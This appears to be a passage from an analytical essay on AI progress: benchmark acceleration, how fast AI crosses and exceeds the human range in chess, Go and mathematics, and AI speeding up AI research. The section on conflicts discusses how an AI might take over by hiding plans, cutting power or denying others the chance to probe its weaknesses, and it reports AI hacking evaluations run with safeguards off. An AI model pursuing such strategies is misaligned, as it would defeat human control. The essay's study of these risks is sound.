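The two largest steps came from OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among earlier models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. If both trend lines are extended to September 2024, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points higher, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

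Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each measure and checked which best predicted the later data. On three measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, the best fit was two straight lines separated by a one-off jump, with the second line two to three times as steep as the first. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

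The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and reward correct ones during training. Progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

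In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. It also reported that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The estimated date of the change therefore depends somewhat on the method.

Stretching the scale can bend a straight line or straighten a curve, as Lewis would object, but a smooth stretch can't create a sharp change in slope. A sharp change at about the same time on several measures is therefore better evidence of a real acceleration than a gentle upward bend on any one of them.

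Overall growth can also accelerate when a fast-growing company or technology gains on a slower one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) adds up the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company does. Epoch's two straight lines have a similar explanation, because a new kind of model improved faster than an older kind and overtook it.

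Progress looks less even over a few months than over a few years. GPT-4 had the highest score for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point. Similarly, no model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5 during the summer of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 166. The trend among earlier reasoning models predicted almost exactly that score for the best model in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

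A model can be on trend overall and still be surprising on a narrower measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon on tasks done without writing out its reasoning. An earlier forecast had put this horizon at 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 tests, compared with four for GPT-5.5. It was also clearly better than GPT-5.5 at tasks that take several consecutive reasoning steps.

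### Tests that went from failure to success

The most abrupt changes are on individual hard tests. One example is Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, the outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

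Steady progress could produce a rise like this. A score of 5 percent means odds of success of 1 to 19, and 97.6 percent means odds of about 41 to 1. If the odds had grown at a constant rate over those 14 months, they would have risen about 60 percent a month, and the score would have passed 50 percent around January 2026. But nobody could have calculated that rate in July 2025 from a single score of 5 percent. Epoch's index was rising steadily, but a forecaster using it would also have needed to know how high a model must score on the index to solve Tier 4 problems.

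The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended one. On December 1, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest network without human help in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never beat the network.

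Lee's figures put GPT-5.6 Sol only four points behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The index doesn't measure hacking directly, so the two models may differ more in that skill than in general. Someone who trusted the trend could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's index score quite well and still not known that it would beat the network. A record of how far each model got before failing would have been more useful.

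### How often technologies jump

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts looked at trends that seemed likely to contain them and still found only about one for every four trends. Many of these trends also cover long periods. If a typical trend lasted 200 years and had a one in four chance of a large jump, the chance of one in any given five years would be about 0.6 percent.

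In its review of AGI, AI Impacts calls the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" and finds no convincing reason to expect a higher rate for AI, though it considers the question open. One argument for a higher rate is that general intelligence might depend on a single simple discovery, but AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Another is that once developers have built one AGI, they can run many copies. But that is true of all software, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on as many machines.

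These arguments are good reasons to doubt a jump as large as those AI Impacts counts, but they are less useful for judging smaller jumps. At 14 points a year, a model would have to be 140 points, or ten years of progress, above the trend on Epoch's index to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Only 108 points separate the weakest model in Epoch's data from the strongest. The arrival of reasoning models and the four-point difference between failing and beating the institute's hardest network are both far below the 140-point threshold.

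### From village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky long argued that AI would pass through the human range almost at once. Although people see a huge difference between a village idiot and Einstein, the two have nearly identical brains compared with a mouse and a chimpanzee. So AI might take years to get from mouse to chimpanzee but very little time to get from an ordinary person to Einstein. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* imagines that last step taking a single day.

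Alexander found this convincing until Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected data on how long computers took to cross the human range. In one field after another, they took decades to get from the level of a mediocre human to that of the best, including about fifty years in chess.

Grace suggested that harmful mutations keep arising in human brains and making them work less well. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, even if building a better one is hard. Two brains may therefore look almost the same even though improving an AI from the level of one to the level of the other takes a great deal of engineering. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained. He preferred the idea that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large. In that case, AI improving at a steady pace could take a long time to cross the human range.

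Alexander also considered the possibility that an AI's skills are uneven. A self-driving car might react much faster than any person but handle an icy road much worse, so that its overall performance stays within the human range for years. He found it odd that very good and very bad skills should so often average out to within that range. Still, today's language models do have uneven skills.

Collier uses these models as evidence against Yudkowsky's picture, writing that "we've had plenty of time in the intermediate zone". GPT-4 could write essays and pass professional exams in March 2023. More than three and a half years later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two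 models score similarly on the index.

AI has taken years to cross the range of human ability, and for some kinds of work it still hasn't finished. Progress was much faster in mathematics. GPT-4 still made mistakes in school arithmetic, and within four years AI was proving famous open conjectures. By comparison, more than sixty years passed between the first AI programs and the first that could hold an ordinary conversation on almost any subject. Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that the crossing would take days, but closer to right if he meant that it would take a small fraction of the total time. Comparing years exaggerates the speedup a little, because companies have spent far more money and used far more computing power on AI in the past few years than anyone did in the decades before.

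## Whether minds can be as far above humans as humans are above apes

How far AI could go beyond the human range is a separate question from how quickly it crosses that range. If there were little left to gain above the human level, even long, steady progress would never put AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 900 years of work in an eight-hour day. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom described it as at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

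Only the third form would clearly create a qualitative gap, because speed and numbers let minds do more of what they can already do. In a 1993 essay, the writer Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A fast human mind is different, because people already know how to build on their own ideas. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, AI that was at first only fast or numerous might later create AI that is qualitatively smarter.

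### Whether there is a second threshold to cross

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could be as far above humans as humans are above apes. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers in a similar sense. They can in principle understand anything that can be understood, because they can keep inventing new ideas and can extend their memory and speed with paper and machines. Apes lack this universality, and Deutsch thinks there is no higher level beyond it. In his view, an AI could think faster or hold more in mind, but a patient person with good enough equipment could follow its reasoning.

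The argument's claim about computers is sound, but its step from computing to explaining is weaker. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person works through the same calculations on paper at one position an hour. The person would need 114 years without sleep to reproduce one second of the program's play, and might still not know why the resulting move was good. It is also hard for people to judge whether their own thinking is universal. People who could write any whole number might think their notation was complete until somebody needed a fraction.

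In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding uses history to reach a conclusion like Deutsch's. Humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that builds up over generations, which Vinding calls zero-to-one differences. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once. People already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly. It could also harvest more energy than people do, but people already harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, while chimpanzees get energy only from their food. Since most of humans' advance over chimpanzees came from culture, Vinding doesn't think a better artificial brain alone would repeat it.

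Vinding quotes two writers who doubt that future minds will be incomprehensible. Robin Hanson argues that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have sciences of the mind to help them. Ramez Naam points out that physics limits what even a computer the size of a solar system could do. Both seem right, but understanding a mind in these general terms gives little protection against it, just as a beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict that the world champion will win but not which move the champion will make next.

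Vinding's argument works for the two changes he names, but it is much less certain that they are the only ones, because he identified them in hindsight. Writing, controlled experiments and computers were also new kinds of things that appeared long after language, and nobody could have listed them as missing beforehand. Differences of degree can also settle a conflict. A rifle improves on a bow only in range, force and rate of fire, but those improvements can be enough to defeat an army of archers.

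Limits of memory and time may also determine which ideas people ever have. Paper can store far more than a person can keep in mind, but someone has to suspect a pattern before writing down the facts that would reveal it. If only a mind that holds a thousand facts at once can see a connection, people might never find it themselves, even if they could understand it once told. This gap would be smaller than the one between humans and chimpanzees, who can't follow a proof however slowly someone explains it, but it could still be very large in practice.

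Readers of the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discussed what AI could do through greater speed and numbers alone. One said that living in a world full of AI running at 30 times human speed would be roughly like waking for one day a month while everyone else carried on as normal, and expected to be overwhelmed after only a few waking days. Another pointed out that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI could copy itself in minutes. An AI that was expert in every field would also not have to wait years for a result in one field to reach specialists in another. A third reader agreed with Vinding that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, which leaves only a difference in speed, but asked how large that difference could be. That seems to be the right question, because neither Deutsch's argument nor Vinding's limits the size of the difference.

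### How far chess and Go programs pulled ahead

Games are the best place to measure a gap above humans, because programs have already opened one. Chess players measure skill on the Elo scale, on which only differences matter. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program that gains 50 Elo points a year has an expected score of 0.57 against the previous year's version, equivalent to winning four games for every three it loses. A spectator might not notice that advantage in a short match. But the odds multiply each year, so after 16 years the program's odds against the original version are (4/3)^16, or about 100 to 1.

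| Years of 50-point gains | Lead in points | Odds against the original | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

Chess programs improved at about this rate. Vinding puts a novice at around 800 points and dates the first computer win over a novice to the 1950s. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,800 when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, so the programs gained some 2,000 points in roughly 40 years. Over the same period, the computing power behind them grew a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, so hardware and software together added around 100 points per doubling. In chess, at least, greater speed improves the quality of play, because a faster program searches further ahead and finds moves that a slower one would miss.

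Chess programs took four decades to catch up with the world champion, but much less time to become far better than the best human players. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996 and lost the second by only a point in 1997. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ to ½. Its score of 0.92 per game is very close to what a gain of 50 rating points a year over eight years would predict, though six games are too few to confirm it.

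Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that there isn't much room above the best humans. He cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest rating a human has reached, is 718 points below that and about 2,600 points above a beginner rated 300. Most of the distance from a beginner to perfect play would lie within the human range, contrary to Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein as close together.

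Chess may understate how far play can surpass the best humans. Good chess by both sides usually ends in a draw, so even a perfect player can't win every game, and ratings bunch together near the top. Other games seem to leave more room for improvement. By DeepMind's own ratings, its 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4 to 1 a year earlier, and it won all 100 games against that version. Ratings can exaggerate differences between closely related programs, but a score of 100 to 0 leaves little doubt that Go can be played far better than Lee played it.

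Even Vinding's 718-point gap is decisive, since it would give Carlsen an expected score of 1.6 percent against a perfect player. But it is quite unlike the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't play chess at all, while a grandmaster who studies a program's move can usually work out its purpose.

Handicap matches show the gap more concretely. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5 to 1 when it started each game without one of its knights. Later versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained specifically for such games and have beaten grandmasters in fast chess despite starting a knight down. A large enough advantage in resources can make up for less skill, but people now need a larger advantage than they used to, and they need more when they have less time to think.

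In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97 percent of its games. The program lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late, though a competent human player would see it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

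The Go program KataGo beats amateurs who play normally, a program built to attack KataGo beats it, and amateurs can beat the attacking program. Elo gives each player a single rating, which can't represent this circle, so an Elo lead can greatly overstate how safe a player is against an opponent who looks for weaknesses instead of playing well.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the original attack. More training had made KataGo stronger without removing the weakness.

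### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

AI's most impressive results outside games are in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was involved in work on the equations, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him and asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

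One way to look for a qualitative gap is to ask whether mathematicians can follow what AI has found. The invariant subspace problem is an encouraging case. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat space within it that the rule never takes points out of. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operator has such a subspace. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same is true of every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum physics. There the subspace must also be closed, meaning that it includes its limit points.

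Mathematicians made partial progress on the invariant subspace problem from 1954 onwards, and several thought they had proved that an invariant subspace always exists, according to the Spanish blog post *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 and withdrew it when readers found a gap. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that an invariant subspace does not always exist. Claude built an operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, and showed that assuming it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

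Nine days before finding the proof, Claude had read a construction from an October OpenAI result on a more modest version of the problem. The OpenAI construction kept its building blocks separate, while Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. So this famous problem was solved in two fairly close steps, both by AI.

People have been able to follow the second step, though they hadn't found the proof themselves. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from Go Check Yourself, a site that re-runs computer proofs, mentions that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published an explanation of the whole construction within days. The site also ran the formal version through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it.

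The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to follow. The hypothesis concerns the inputs at which a certain function equals zero, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20 after months of work with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

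The claimed proof described in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) had no accompanying paper. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 12 years to read them once. Torres also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

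Nobody yet knows whether the proof's length comes from deep new ideas or from an inefficient route. Alpöge expects others to simplify it a great deal, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks it as the least "digested" of three new results. From a first look, he thinks it draws on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. If so, the proof would be enormous but built from parts that specialists already know.

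Mathematicians did understand an earlier AI proof, which OpenAI announced on October 6, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. They had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected old concepts in ways nobody had noticed. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

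People can quickly simplify such proofs with AI's help. A related result from the same batch ruled out certain exceptional zeros that number theorists had worried about for decades, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes a race to find shorter proofs of it, including a three-page one by Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another, generally asks an AI for the main ideas of AI papers rather than reading them directly, then tries to fill in the details and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

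People stated the problems, wrote the checking programs, confirmed the answers and are learning the methods, partly from AI. No chimpanzee can do anything like this with a human proof. The evidence supports Deutsch and Vinding's view that people can understand what AI discovers, but not the idea that people can keep up with AI in making discoveries. Alpöge, who had guided the search, wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

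AI has also become much faster at finding mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo attempted to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The advantage here is speed, and any expert can check whether the reported problems are real.

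The Riemann proof could still provide the first good evidence of a gap in understanding if specialists studied it for ten years with the best tools and could confirm every step but never explain why the argument worked. A few weeks of confusion about 17 million lines of code is not evidence of such a gap.

### The same models at ordinary work

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that if AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians losing their jobs would be the least of our problems. Yet Hong's study of Epoch's own work, published three days before Alpöge's announcement, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

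*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the work, with tasks that include graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch judges the results as it would judge a colleague's.

In November, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at one task, analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The last weakness is probably the most serious, because a system that can't recognise better work has no good way to improve its own. In mathematics, much of that evaluation can be left to Lean, a program that checks proofs.

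The comparison with Alpöge's result isn't quite fair, because Alpöge used an internal model and guided it for months, while Epoch tested released models on everyday tasks. The scores may also be rising quickly. The best models averaged 65 percent in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November, though the increase could partly reflect changes in the tasks or the grading. Still, the two results make it hard to place AI on a single scale with apes at the bottom and people in the middle, because an AI can be far above the best humans at finding proofs and below an ordinary employee at deciding which of its findings matter.

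### From winning games to winning conflicts

People who worry about AI care about the gap between humans and apes mainly because humans control what happens to apes. Being better at chess or mathematics doesn't give anyone that kind of control.

Humans and chimpanzees are also only one case of a cleverer animal living beside a less clever one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live among leopards, which are presumably less intelligent, yet leopards sometimes kill them and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to prevent it. The essay identifies no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area rules it, and suggests that humans may have come to dominate because they crossed some qualitative divide. Even humans gained control only long after they evolved large brains.

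AI might not face such a delay, since it starts with human technology and knowledge. But a real conflict differs from a game, and one side can have much larger advantages than Smerdon's extra knight. Chess players normally begin with equal forces, see the whole board and have to accept the result. In a conflict, one side can start with far more resources, hide its plans, find allies or switch off the other side's electricity.

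Intelligence can even be a disadvantage in some conflicts. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both die. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, even a brilliant opponent has no better choice than to swerve. One reader of the essay uses this example to argue that a less clever side can win by committing first, though a faster opponent may commit sooner.

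An AI that lagged behind people in some fields, such as graphic design, could still be dangerous if it were far ahead at breaking into computers or persuading people. A takeover would depend on the particular abilities needed to get and keep control. An AI's difficulty in judging its own work is more reassuring than its difficulty with design, because long plans fail when nobody notices what is going wrong.

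Having many copies would help an AI less if they all had the same weakness. Many of a thousand human Go players would see that KataGo's ring of stones was in danger, but most of a thousand copies of KataGo would miss it. A similar weakness in an AI far ahead of humans could be hard to find. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's by having their own program play it repeatedly, with access to its neural network, and an AI trying to win a real conflict would have strong reason to refuse them that practice.

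## What happens when AI speeds up AI research

An AI that is good at AI research helps to produce a better AI, which can then do more research. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, progress accelerates even though no single step is large. Chess programs, by contrast, became far better than any human player without speeding up AI research.

### A loop described by one number

Suppose a company has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of computer chips, so its research can speed up only because its AI software gets better. Call the total research effort so far E and the quality of the software Q. A simple model of the loop is

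Q = E^r, with the pace of new research effort proportional to Q.

The exponent r is the number of times quality doubles when total effort doubles. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the company now works 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2 / 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before.

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress continues but slows. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year. In its first row, people do all the research at a constant pace.

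| | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings of effort |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| r = 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years |
| r = 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| r = 1.2 | 0.87 | 6 years |

Even when r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 13 percent less time than the last. But the sixth doubling takes half as long as the first, and the eleventh takes a quarter as long. The critical value of r is 1, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and growth just above it looks much like growth just below it for a while.

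### What could stop the acceleration

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, all the doubling times would add up to 7.7 years, after which quality would be infinite. That can't happen, so something must reduce r or limit the pace of research before then.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider two obstacles to a runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Training an AI from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often takes a lot of computing power. They think workarounds could still allow such a loop. For example, a company might improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or try ideas on small models first.

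Even if the workarounds fail, progress could remain very fast. Suppose no doubling of effort can take less than three months. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one year, the acceleration would stop after ten doublings. But quality would then keep rising about 2.3-fold every three months, or 28-fold a year.

A shortage of computing power could be a tighter limit. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff has a parameter, ρ, for how much a shortage of one input holds back the rest, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten. If research labour and computing power matter equally, the standard formula is

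output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson set ρ to −0.5, based on similar cases elsewhere in the economy. At that value, if labour and computing power both start at 1 and computing power stays there, unlimited AI labour can raise research output only fourfold. If ρ is almost zero, output is close to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, so 100 times as much labour gives about ten times the output, and there is no ceiling. No company has ever had millions of AI researchers, so nobody has measured ρ for one.

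Researchers will also eventually reach a limit where there are no more improvements to find. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far away that limit is, partly by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In a comment, Davidson called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a wider range would be fair. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

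### How quick and how big

Davidson's 2023 calculation shows why people expect research to speed up so much once AI can do all of it. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 years of one person's work. Davidson assumed that the easy ideas would be gone by the time AGI arrives, so a doubling would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. A tenth of the computers that trained the first AGI might run 100 million copies, which could do that work in about two weeks if they worked in parallel with no loss of efficiency, though Davidson allowed about a month.

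In Davidson's full model, AI improves with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. He guessed that AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every job as to do a fifth of them. Progress accelerates in the model because better AI attracts more investment and speeds up research. Some of Davidson's dates already look far too late. He expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034, and Alexander already doubted that date in 2023.

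Even if the first doubling took a month, the acceleration could be short or long. To estimate how long it would last, Davidson and Houlden combined the initial speed-up with r and the distance to the limits of software. They put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. By AI Impacts' method of counting, ten years of progress in one year would put AI nine years ahead of the earlier trend, just short of a moderate discontinuity.

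Treating quality as a single number hides the possibility that even a huge group of first-year students could never do the work of one brilliant researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

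AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, an AI that could do half the tasks instantly would raise research output at most about sixfold, and one that could do 90 percent of them, at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

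Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the smaller one. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.51-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.36-fold, which gives an r of ln 2.51 / ln 2.36, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths. Each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives an r of 3.45, far above the critical value.

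All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both versions of r exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, only efficiency grew too slowly. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

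In the simulations, any lasting acceleration counts as an explosion, however mild. In the simple model, if r were 1.07, each doubling would take less than 5 percent less time than the one before. Software would have to become about 40,000 times better before the pace of progress doubled, compared with 64 times better if r were 1.2. An r just above 1 may therefore make less practical difference than the word "explosion" implies.

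The estimates of r are also shaky. Tadepalli lists central values from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. One problem is that computing power grew alongside research staff, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments, which a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't run. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so it can't settle this. It also leaves out full automation of research and any AI that chooses research directions better than the best humans, both of which could make an explosion more likely.

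### A speed-up at one company

The best direct evidence that the loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

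*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

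METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The best public scores don't show a clear doubling, since GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the trend of earlier reasoning models. Part of Anthropic's acceleration could come from catching up with methods that its rivals already used.

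Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in overall AI progress would mean a much larger speed-up for researchers. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing power still grows at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both researchers and experiments. If these also matter equally, and there is no ceiling on the gains from adding labour, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas.

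Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, surprisingly close to Cotra's calculation that tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. But her result depends heavily on how easily labour can make up for scarce computing power. If ρ, which measures this, is −0.5, as Davidson assumes, tripling software progress would take about 42 times as much labour. If the staff's reports are accurate, either computing power is less of a bottleneck than Davidson assumed or software progress has sped up less than threefold.

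The doubling also doesn't show that r is above 1. Whatever the value of r, research speeds up as AI takes over work that people used to do. If r is below 1, that gain fades as new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic would have to keep accelerating for some time, without a matching increase in chips or staff, before anyone could tell whether r is above 1.

### What AI can't yet do by itself

Tests of whether AI can do research alone have had much less impressive results. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method, meaning a way to improve a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models being tested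 had never seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access.

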